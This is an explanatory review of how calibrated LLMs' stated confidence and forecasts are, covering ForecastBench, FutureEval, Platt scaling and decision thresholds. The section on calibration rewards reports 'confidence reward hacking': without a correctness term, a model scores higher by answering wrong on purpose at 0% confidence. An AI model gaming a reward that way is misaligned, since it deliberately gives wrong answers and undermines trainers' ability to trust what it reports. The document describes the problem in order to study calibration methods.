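Dharshan Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness at all. The experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) has two stages, an answer with a confidence rating and then a decision about whether to use the answer. It works as follows:

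1. The model answers a question. Where possible, Kumaran also records the token probability of the chosen answer and adjusts it using a separate set of questions, so that it is calibrated.
2. In a new query, the model sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It gives either a number or one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in the prompt mentions a later decision.
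3. In a further query, the model sees the question and answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know".
4. Kumaran calculates how well each measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates the answers the model committed to from those it withheld. Both results are AUCs.

He tested four non-reasoning models and four reasoning models on questions ranging from factual trivia to expert-level problems. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. In the non-reasoning models, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

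Part of this could happen even if the model's stated confidence were a genuine estimate of correctness. If that estimate were imprecise and the model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below 60%, confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only moderately well.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, what remained of the phrase ratings still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's commitment to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the model's evidence about correctness. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better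 than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also examined the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, immediately after they had answered. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain with an AUC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the question about committing. The activity predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. When he altered Gemma 4's activity along a direction specific to stated confidence, the model abstained either more often or less often.

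The experiment doesn't identify what kind of training causes this, and Kumaran stresses that stated confidence still predicts correctness better than chance. But the results suggest that "95% sure" partly measures how readily the model offers an answer, which is a poor substitute for the probability that the answer is right.

### Ranking answers and training for calibration

A stated confidence that is too high can still help in deciding which answers to check first. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. In Kumaran's experiment, the AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers by stated confidence ranged from 0.51, which is about chance, to 0.77. So someone with fifty answers from one model may save time by checking the ones with the lowest stated confidence first, but how much depends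 on the model and the questions.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. One reward, which Damani and colleagues proposed, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (p − c)².

The second term is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, p, so the model scores best by stating p. The first term grows with p, so answers that are more likely to be right also score higher.

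Without the point awarded for a right answer, a model would do better by deliberately answering wrongly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70%, would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can happen on practical datasets.

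Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extend the reward by having the model also state its confidence in its working. When the answer is wrong, confidence in the working costs the model points. When the answer is right, it loses points for any difference between the two confidence figures. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on other subjects:

| Reward used in training | Right, maths | Calibration error, maths | Right, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
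|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56% | 0.42 | 51% | 0.34 |
| Right answers only | 67% | 0.32 | 47% | 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 66% | 0.16 | 51% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66% | 0.15 | 52% | 0.17 |

Rewarding models only for right answers made their calibration worse on unfamiliar subjects. Both calibration rewards corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy, and the simpler one produced most of the improvement. Confidence and accuracy still differed by about 17 percentage points on average (an error of 0.17). Lee and Lee tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't find out whether a developer has used a reward of this kind.

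### What "95% sure" means to a user

If a model nearly always gets a kind of question right, a user can roughly trust its "95% sure", and the true chance that the answer is right may be higher. The science and reading questions showed this pattern. But the user needs evidence that the questions are easy for that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 99% confidence on true-or-false trivia, which sounds easy, but was right 85% of the time.

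On questions that are hard for the model, the chance that the answer is right may be far below 95%. The larger Llama 3.1 stated 90% confidence on the logic puzzles but got 38% right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average gaps of 60 to 78 points between stated confidence and accuracy in its tests, which included a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that was right only 16% of the time. Users can't spot these failures from the stated confidence alone, because the ranges overlap. On the logic puzzles, the seven models that did badly stated average confidences of 64% to 90%, and the four that did well stated 82% to 100%. To find out whether a model's answers are reliable, the user has to test it on similar questions with known answers.

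A model's "95% sure" can't be converted into a chance of being right in a field where nobody has tested the model. It is weak evidence that the answer is more reliable than one it rates at 60%, and even that assumes the model ranks answers in this field as well as it does elsewhere.

The logistics manager's model gives an 8% chance of a strike, which amounts to 92% confidence that there won't be one. If that confidence is 9 points too high, as it was on average in Michael and colleagues' study, the chance of a strike is 17% and the firm should still wait. If it is 25 points too high, as on the logic puzzles, the chance is 33% and the firm should reroute. The manager can't use either gap as a correction, because both were measured on questions with settled answers, not forecasts. Forecasts may instead be underconfident, as Alur and colleagues found when models' forecasts fell too close to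 50%.

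## How accurate AI forecasts of real events are

Most of the tests in the previous section used questions that already had answers. To test forecasts, researchers need to collect the probabilities before the events and then wait for the outcomes. If they use past events, a model may remember the outcome from its training. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-SoccerArena* that asking a model to forecast from an earlier date doesn't guarantee that it will ignore what it learned about later events.

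Several groups now test AI forecasts on events that haven't happened yet. In the largest of these tests, the best AI forecasting systems score about as well as skilled human forecasters. Ordinary chatbots have a weaker record.

### What a forecasting system adds to a chatbot

Cassi AI's forecasting system, which led the ForecastBench tournament in July 2026, combines web research with several separate forecasts, much like the systems described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has published an outline of how it works:

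1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

For the port, the sub-questions might include when the dockworkers' contract expires and whether the union has called a strike ballot. A ballot called last week won't be in a chatbot's training data, so the chatbot can find it only by searching the web, which it may not do even when it has the option. When Schröder and colleagues let seven models search the web, one did so for fewer than half its forecasts.

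Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that show how much the extra work helps. It enters its own simple bots against other people's, and gives all of its bots the same prompt. The prompt contains the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. The model is instructed to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and then to give a probability. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next. In spring 2026 only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20, and none reached the top ten.

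The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and research services in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus cautions that this description comes from the bot's maker and doesn't show which part of the design made it win. Still, the best systems' results may not apply to a single question typed into a chat window.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable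 from superforecasters.

The Institute tested whether each entry's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, so none of the tests found evidence of a real difference by that standard. This doesn't show that the entries were as accurate as the superforecasters, because a real gap can go undetected in a small or noisy sample.

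Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill. They often concern one-off events, whereas the data questions reward looking up many figures and calculating base rates, which gives language models an advantage.

In its announcement, the Institute cautioned that the AI systems and the superforecasters had answered different questions, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Many of the 95% confidence intervals also overlap substantially, which the Institute says is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

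*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, criticises how ForecastBench collected its human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objections don't depend on that. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their numbers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench does use the group's median, which removes some individual error, but taking a median doesn't let forecasters point out what others have missed.

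Good Judgment also disputes that the market questions test judgment about unusual events. Two of the Institute's example questions are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could answer both mainly from sports and climate data.

### How much the forecasts add to the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A model that only repeated the price would look accurate but give a user no information beyond the price.

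In August 2026, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what such a copier would score. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis uses ForecastBench's public data and scoring code, so others can check it. The scale is the Brier Index, which subtracts the square root of an adjusted Brier score from 1 and multiplies by 100, so higher is better:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
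|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copier who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the simple models were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. With it, they were much more accurate, but still less accurate than the price itself. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

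Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, were significantly more accurate, but not after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have been roughly as good as the market. If all 90 were exactly as good, about two would still have looked significantly better by chance.

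Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. On that test, both beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it had already ranked first on a long list, largely on the same questions.

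The headline count is also slightly unfair to the entries. It scores them against the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and a little more accurate than the price they were shown. Dominus mistakenly describes them as losing to the older price. Measured against that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard still did no better than copying it would have.

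The same analysis compares humans and AI systems by how much each beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different set of questions. Ranking them this way assumes that a lead over the market is equally hard to gain on both sets. Forecasters in general did better relative to the market when its price was near 50%, so a different mix of questions could distort the ranking. When Dominus adjusted for the mix, the superforecasters' lead changed by only 0.0006.

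Good Judgment also reports a Financial Times test on past interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. An AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and according to its explanation for one decision, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters do beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, but this is thin evidence. If the market was at 92%, its squared error was only 0.0064, and anyone who said 100% out of overconfidence would have scored as well as the superforecasters.

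If a liquid market covers an event, a user can look up the price and consider what information the AI system has that traders lack. A strike at a single port is unlikely to have such a market, so the manager has to rely on the system's own research.

### Professionals against bots

Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that its professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025. In the FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chooses the bot team by its members' scores on other questions, so a bot can't get in through luck on the shared ones. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

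| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) contains the latest figures. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 94% of the time. Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.247 for spring, but that counted only gaps in the professionals' favour. Counting gaps in both directions, as the summer figure does, would make it about 0.49. The change between the two seasons was also well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784).

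Professional forecasters have done better than the bots in all six comparisons, but the last two were too close to show that the professionals are still better. The spring results were consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by a wider margin when they did better.

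This near-tie involves a combination of the best bots, which most users don't have. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Adding weaker bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 entrants in summer scored −12.08. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Many top forecasters now use AI for research, so the contest doesn't compare bots with unaided humans.

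The bots' most striking result came in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter, and had no obvious reason to play them down. With so many entrants, the winner of a single season was probably lucky as well as good. FutureEval is better evidence because it compares a fixed set of teams on identical questions.

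### Whether the probabilities match the outcomes

A high place in a tournament doesn't guarantee good calibration, and two recent studies appear to disagree about how well calibrated models' forecasts are.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The sample consisted of 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. They covered sports, politics, entertainment, companies and other subjects. The models received only the question and its description, with an instruction to be calibrated. All five were overconfident:

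| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

Nel also reports calibration errors of up to 0.395 (for GPT-5.2), but that figure is probably inflated. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was apparently giving its confidence in its own answer instead. If so, the calculation counted a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". The same problem affects three of the other models less severely. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because they compare confidence in the chosen answer with how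 often that answer was right.

Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly followed the instruction, gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%. Seven of them (19%) happened. The manager's 8% would fall in this group, and 19% is almost exactly her threshold for rerouting. With only 36 events, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Access to news, which the model lacked, might also have prevented some of its mistakes.

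Schröder and colleagues had seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. For each match, the models gave the probabilities of a win for either side and a draw. The researchers averaged the seven models' forecasts from the day before each match and compared the averages with the results. In some probability ranges, the averages didn't match how often the outcomes happened, but there was no consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

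Both findings can be true because the tasks were different. World Cup matches resemble one another, and there is a large public record of how often favourites win. KalshiBench's questions have much less in common. Even within KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.193 on sports but 0.357 on "mentions", which are bets on whether someone will say a particular word. The second score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

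The form of the answer may also affect how accurate the probabilities are. In KalshiBench, the models chose a side and then gave a number for it, and GPT-5.2's misreading suggests that some of them rated their commitment to that side. The football models had to divide 100% among three outcomes and separately rate their overall confidence. Schröder and colleagues found that this confidence rating wasn't calibrated but was useful for ranking forecasts. The outcome rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the most confident group.

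Other explanations are less convincing. Averaging several models can cancel errors in opposite directions, but the seven football models gave such similar probabilities (average correlation 0.943) that there was little to cancel. Access to news can be at most part of the explanation, because half of the football forecasts came from models without web search. Search improved the Brier score only from 0.535 to 0.512, on the version of the score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. The newer models may be better calibrated, but no one has run them on both sets of questions. The sample of 104 matches is also too small to rule out a bias of several percentage points, especially at the low probabilities that matter most to the manager.

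In the football study, too, the models may owe some of their good calibration to copying, in this case from bookmakers' odds, which aren't available for a port strike. With web search two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497, while the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. The models also mentioned markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often when they could search than when they couldn't.

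### Questions the tests don't reach

All these tests mostly cover events that settle soon. The KalshiBench sample covers 46 days, and the spring FutureEval questions settled between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which require more judgment, had not yet settled. Events further in the future are harder to forecast. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. These tests provide no comparable figure for AI systems, and a good record over three months is weak support for a forecast about 2040.

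People also disagree about how well AI systems handle questions with little data. Good Judgment describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which many respondents thought AI did well on weather, sports and finance but struggled with geopolitics, where the evidence is sparse and depends on context. *Tetlock Among the Machines* is more favourable. It argues that human forecasters often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

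In FutureEval's spring 2026 results, the bot team trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because they come from only 63 yes-or-no, 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions. If the pattern is real, the professionals are better than the bots at questions like the manager's.

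None of these results shows how well AI systems answer conditional questions, such as "If a mediator joins the talks, how likely is a strike?" Researchers can score such a forecast only when the condition comes true, so they need many more questions to get the same amount of evidence. Causal questions, such as "Would a mediator make a strike less likely?", are even harder because they compare two futures, only one of which will happen. The answer to the conditional question doesn't settle the causal one. If mediators join only when talks are going badly, strikes may be more common after they arrive, even though mediators prevent some. A union or port official deciding what to offer needs such answers, but the manager doesn't, because rerouting one ship won't affect the dispute.

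Another gap is how accurately AI systems forecast AI progress. FutureEval includes some questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date, but Metaculus reports no separate score for them. People have found AI progress difficult to forecast. In the survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The Institute announced likely parity five months later, which falls short of beating the superforecasters but came sooner than those dates suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who simply extended the existing trend had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

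## Correcting the number and comparing it with the decision threshold

If a model's past estimates have been wrong in a consistent way, its user can correct the next one with a rule learned from those errors. This is called recalibration. To do it properly, the user needs a record of the model's earlier estimates on similar questions and what happened each time.

### The log-odds rule

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can push an estimate below 0 or above 100%, so the usual rule works on log-odds instead. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The rule is

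corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The slope, b, corrects overconfidence and underconfidence. When a is 0, a slope below 1 moves every estimate towards 50% and a slope above 1 moves it away. The constant, a, raises or lowers all the estimates together, which helps if the source's estimates for this kind of event are consistently too low. A statistics program finds the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Researchers call this method Platt scaling.

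For the port, the stated odds are 0.08 / 0.92, or 0.087, and the log-odds are −2.44. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, the corrected log-odds are −1.22, which gives odds of 0.295 and a probability of 0.295 / 1.295, or about 23%. The expected loss from waiting rises from $8,000 to about $23,000, which is more than the $20,000 cost of rerouting, so rerouting becomes the better choice.

The slope of 0.5 is an illustration, but a plausible one. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5's lowest estimates averaged 5.4%, while the events happened 19% of the time, and a slope of 0.5 would correct 5.4% to 19%. That result rests on just 36 events, however, and a slightly higher slope could change the manager's decision, because the firm should reroute only if the slope is below about 0.57.

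The correction can also go the other way. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too close to 50%, so they use a slope of √3, or about 1.73. The two slopes have very different effects:

| Stated estimate | Corrected with b = 0.5 | Corrected with b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| 8% | 23% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

A manager who applied the wrong one would be worse off than if she had left the 8% alone.

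### How long the record has to be

Suppose the model gave a 90% probability to each of 64 events whose outcomes are now known, and such events actually happen 80% of the time. The standard error measures how much the share of events that happened typically differs from the true rate by luck. For n cases and a true rate q, it is √(q(1 − q) / n), which here is √(0.16 / 64), or 5 percentage points. The 10-point gap between 90% and 80% is therefore two standard errors, roughly the minimum that researchers usually accept as evidence of a real difference. Even with 64 cases, luck would make the observed gap smaller than 10 points about half the time.

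By the same calculation, the manager would need about 32 past estimates near 8% to distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 23%. These estimates should come from separate disputes, because ten estimates of the same dispute provide little more evidence than one.

Few firms have 32 similar cases. A firm with fewer can fit a single slope, with *a* fixed at 0, using the model's estimates at every level from 1% to 99%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from a new setting were enough to recover most of the lost calibration. This is compatible with the figure of 64, which is for testing a single level, because the 50 examples were only used to estimate one or two numbers for the whole range.

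Another remedy is to combine the correction for a small category with one based on a larger record. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits one correction to all its questions and another to each category, then gives the category correction a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of cases in the category. Suppose the slope fitted to the manager's ten port disputes is 0.2, and the slope fitted to several hundred other questions is 0.8. The port disputes get a weight of 10/60, so the blended slope is 0.7. Using the ten disputes alone would have changed her 8% to 38%. The blended slope changes it to 15%, so the firm waits.

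Even with no record, she can work backwards from the decision and ask whether this model could plausibly be overconfident enough to have a slope below 0.57.

However she gets the correction, she should test it on cases she didn't use to fit it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a and b on half of its cases and applied them to the other half. Calibration error fell, but the models' ability to rank the cases hardly changed. This is expected, because a rule with a positive slope never changes the order of the estimates. If the model gives 8% both to ports that close and to ports that don't, no choice of a and b will separate them.

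The test should use the Brier score as well as calibration error, because a correction with a slope of 0 could replace every estimate with the base rate. The estimates would then be well calibrated but useless for telling ports apart. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of corrections carried from one subject to another, relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure.

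### Results of correcting AI forecasts

Dai and colleagues compared Platt scaling with their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a 1-billion-parameter model that turns another model's forecast into a distribution of possible probabilities. The average of that distribution is the corrected estimate. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 settled questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The calibrator takes the question as input along with the estimate, so it can correct a forecast about a strike differently from one about an election.

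These are the Brier scores from their study and two others (lower is better, and scores from different studies aren't comparable):

| Forecasts | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues' system, average of ten runs | Fixed slope of 1.73 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| The same | Platt scaling fitted on the same set of questions | 0.1140 | 0.1071 |
| The same | Platt scaling fitted on a different set | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |
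| GPT-5.1 with web search | Fixed slope of 1.73 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Platt scaling | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-32B, on questions from a new platform | Platt scaling | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| The same | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.238 | 0.228 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling achieved most of the improvement, and it needs only a spreadsheet of past estimates. The calibrator also raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, which Platt scaling can't do. But a correction can't supply information the model never had, and neither method came close to the human forecasters, who scored 0.061 on the same questions.

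Corrections often fail when applied to new questions. A Platt correction fitted to Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions made its forecasts on Kalshi questions worse, raising the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. The calibrator lowered the error to 0.059. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one new platform, and Dai and colleagues had removed sports, weather and cryptocurrency questions from their data.

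These corrections can also fail when the model changes. The GPT-5.1 result comes from Yuan and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory as Alur and colleagues and applied the same slope of 1.73. That slope had improved the earlier system's score by about 6%, but it made the GPT-5.1 system's score 1.7% worse. The questions were different too, so the model may not be the only cause. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that Platt scaling slightly improved forecasts made with Kimi K2.5 but produced no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

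Even the direction of the correction depends on how the system produces its number. Dai and colleagues found that single estimates from a model were overconfident, while Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten forecasts by making it more extreme. The difference may be partly because averaging tends to pull extreme forecasts towards the middle. If the manager's record comes from an older model or a different prompt, or if she used to take one answer and now averages five, her old slope is only a guess.

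### Acting on partly calibrated estimates

A firm with a single threshold doesn't need every estimate to be calibrated. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a weaker property called decision calibration is enough. To check for it, the firm splits past estimates into those below 20% and those above, since the two groups call for different actions. In each group, the average estimate should equal the share of events that happened. If both match, acting on the estimates as stated has the best worst-case result of any rule based on the estimates alone.

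In the port example, suppose the model has given 50 estimates below 20%, with an average of 8%, and four of the 50 ports closed. Waiting every time would have lost the firm $400,000, while rerouting every time would have cost it $1 million. The loss from waiting depends only on how many ports closed, not on which estimates were too high or too low. The firm could try rerouting whenever the estimate was above 15%, but it has no evidence that those estimates were too low, and it would lose money if they were accurate.

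If 12 of the 50 ports had closed, waiting would have cost $1.2 million. In that case, the firm should reroute even when the model's estimate is 8%, and the firm can learn this by counting closures, without fitting a or b.

The guarantee covers average costs over many decisions and assumes that future cases resemble past ones. It also depends on which groups the firm has checked. Suppose the firm knows only that estimates between 10% and 30% average 18%, and that 18% of those ports closed. Kiyani and colleagues' cautious rule then treats every estimate in the band as 18%, so the firm would wait even when the estimate is 25%. This protects the firm if differences between estimates within the band don't reflect real differences in risk, but it discards useful information if they do.

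Their experiments used forecasts of bicycle rentals to choose staffing levels, and compared this kind of cautious rule with one that took the forecasts at face value. In ordinary conditions, the cautious rule's average payoff was slightly lower, at 0.463 against 0.474. In conditions designed to hurt a user who trusted the forecasts, it was higher, at 0.412 against 0.393. The forecasts came from a small neural network, and nobody has shown that the loss in ordinary conditions is as small with language models.

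### Similar forecasts, different bets

A user can have a good probability estimate and still act on it badly. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money at real bookmakers' odds.

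All four agents rated the same result most likely in 92% of the matches, and their Brier scores were almost equal (on the scale from 0 to 2). Their returns ranged from −18% to +10%:

| Agent | Brier score | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
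| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |

Claude narrowly had the best Brier score of the four agents but the worst return. It mentioned the betting market in every forecast, but bet against the favourite more often than not. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident, whereas Grok did the opposite. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the agents made.

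In betting, a small error in a probability can lead to a losing bet because the threshold is close to the estimate. At odds that return $4 for every $1 staked, a bet makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 25%. An agent that puts the chance at 28% would calculate an expected gain of 12%, but if the true chance is 24%, the bet loses 4% on average. The agents' probabilities followed the market's very closely, so whether a bet looked attractive often depended on a difference of a few percentage points, which could easily have been an error.

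The returns are weak evidence about which agent bets well. Claude made 73 bets. If they were equal in size and each had a one-in-three chance of winning at fair odds, the standard error of the return would be about 17 percentage points, so a loss of 18% could well be bad luck. In this tournament, favourites also won more often than their odds implied, which helped agents that backed them. There is stronger evidence that nearly identical forecasts led to very different bets. The manager can guard against this by setting her 20% threshold before she sees the estimate and by not letting the model choose the action.

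Ding and colleagues also found that all four agents were underconfident, in that their top picks won more often than the agents' stated probabilities implied. A slope fitted to these matches would be above 1, but partly because favourites won unusually often that month. Applying that slope to the manager's 8% would move it in the wrong direction if her model is overconfident about strikes.

### When 1% and 3% call for different actions

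Suppose the firm also has $1 million of refrigerated medicine passing through the port. A day-long power cut would ruin it, and backup refrigeration costs $20,000, so the threshold is 2%. At a 1% chance of a power cut, the expected loss is $10,000 and the firm should do without the backup. At 3%, the expected loss is $30,000 and the firm should pay for the backup.

Mild overconfidence is enough to change this decision. Correcting for a slope of 0.76 raises a 1% estimate to 3%, whereas the strike decision changes only if the slope is below 0.57. Some systems can't express the difference between 1% and 3%; Murphy's agent, for example, can't submit a probability below 2%. The difference also has little effect on average scores. If the true chance is 3%, a forecaster who always says 1% has a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who always says 3%, but the mistake costs this firm an average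 of $10,000 each time.

A track record is also unlikely to help, since it would take about 290 past cases to tell 1% from 3% by the two-standard-error test. With 100 cases and a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing at most one event is still about one in five. For power cuts, the port's own records are a better starting point. Two day-long cuts in 20 years would mean a chance of about 0.2% in any one week.

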